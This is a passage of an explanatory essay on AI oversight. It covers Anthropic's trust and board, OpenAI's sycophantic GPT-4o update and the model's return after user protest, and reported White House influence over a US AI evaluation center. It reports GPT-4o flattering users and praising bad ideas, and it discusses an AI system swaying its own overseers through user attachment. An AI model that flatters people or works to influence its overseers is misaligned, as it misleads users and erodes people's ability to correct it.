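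It is also unclear what the trust can do about a particular model. A Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Choosing directors is a slow way to stop a decision, though, and Frazier found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide on dangerous releases. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October had two members, both elected by the trust, so an executive who wanted the committee's support needed to convince two people.

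Anthropic's arrangement has not yet had a public test like OpenAI's, so nobody knows whether its directors could dismiss a popular founder and make the dismissal last.

### Two decisions about GPT-4o

Most decisions about AI models never reach a board. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered people and praised bad ideas. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update, began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished, and wrote in early May that going ahead had been the wrong call.

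The people in favour of release had numbers to set against the testers' impression. Correct objections often lose this way, even when nobody acts in bad faith. The numbers were also biased in the model's favour. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training, which probably made the model more flattering, and then took users' approval as a reason to release it. Flattery also fell outside the company's most formal review. That same month, OpenAI had revised its framework, removing persuasion from the dangers it tracked and leaving it to other policies.

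OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around the old model and others had grown attached to it, and they complained loudly. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Users' complaints helped to get the flattering update withdrawn in April, but in August public pressure reversed a decision that may have been sound. The August protesters had some fair points, since they had paid for a service that changed overnight. In both episodes, OpenAI gave way to large numbers of users far more readily than to a few testers. It could have made the testers' doubts count by deciding beforehand that a serious objection would delay the launch until someone had investigated it. Afterwards, it said that it would treat problems with a model's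 behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

The return of GPT-4o is also the closest of these cases to an AI system influencing its own overseers. People grew fond of the model because of its agreeable manner, and their fondness helped reverse a decision to remove it. The model need not have been trying to survive, since customers also protest when a company discontinues a popular car.

In all of these cases, people, not AI systems, did the persuading and applied the pressure. This is only weak reassurance, because influence by an AI system would leave few traces. A trustee who relies on a chatbot's summary of a long safety report when voting has no reason to mention it in the minutes.

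### The US government's evaluator

Government evaluators can test models without depending on a developer for income, but they have superiors too. In the United States, a small division of the Commerce Department does this work, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It relies on two former officials who would not give their names. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

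Signs of a change had appeared earlier. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months before.

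Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It needs the attention because even an independent evaluator isn't much use if nobody in power listens to it. It also needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

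No one has shown that the White House altered a finding. The reporting also doesn't make clear what "informally" means. An informal arrangement is worrying mainly because it creates no record. If a formal superior orders a change to a report, there may be a memo that Congress can demand. If someone suggests by telephone that a result needs more work, there may be no record, and the official who takes the call can't easily tell whether it is advice or an instruction.

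The center was already in a poor position to resist. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since been running both. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Publishing every result on a fixed schedule makes interference harder to hide, because outsiders can treat a missing report as a warning. If a center publishes nothing, they can't tell whether a finding was suppressed or never existed.

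The center is also short of experts, and its independence rules make the shortage worse. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser there, but because he now sits on OpenAI's foundation board, he has to stay out of every matter involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, even those of rivals' models.
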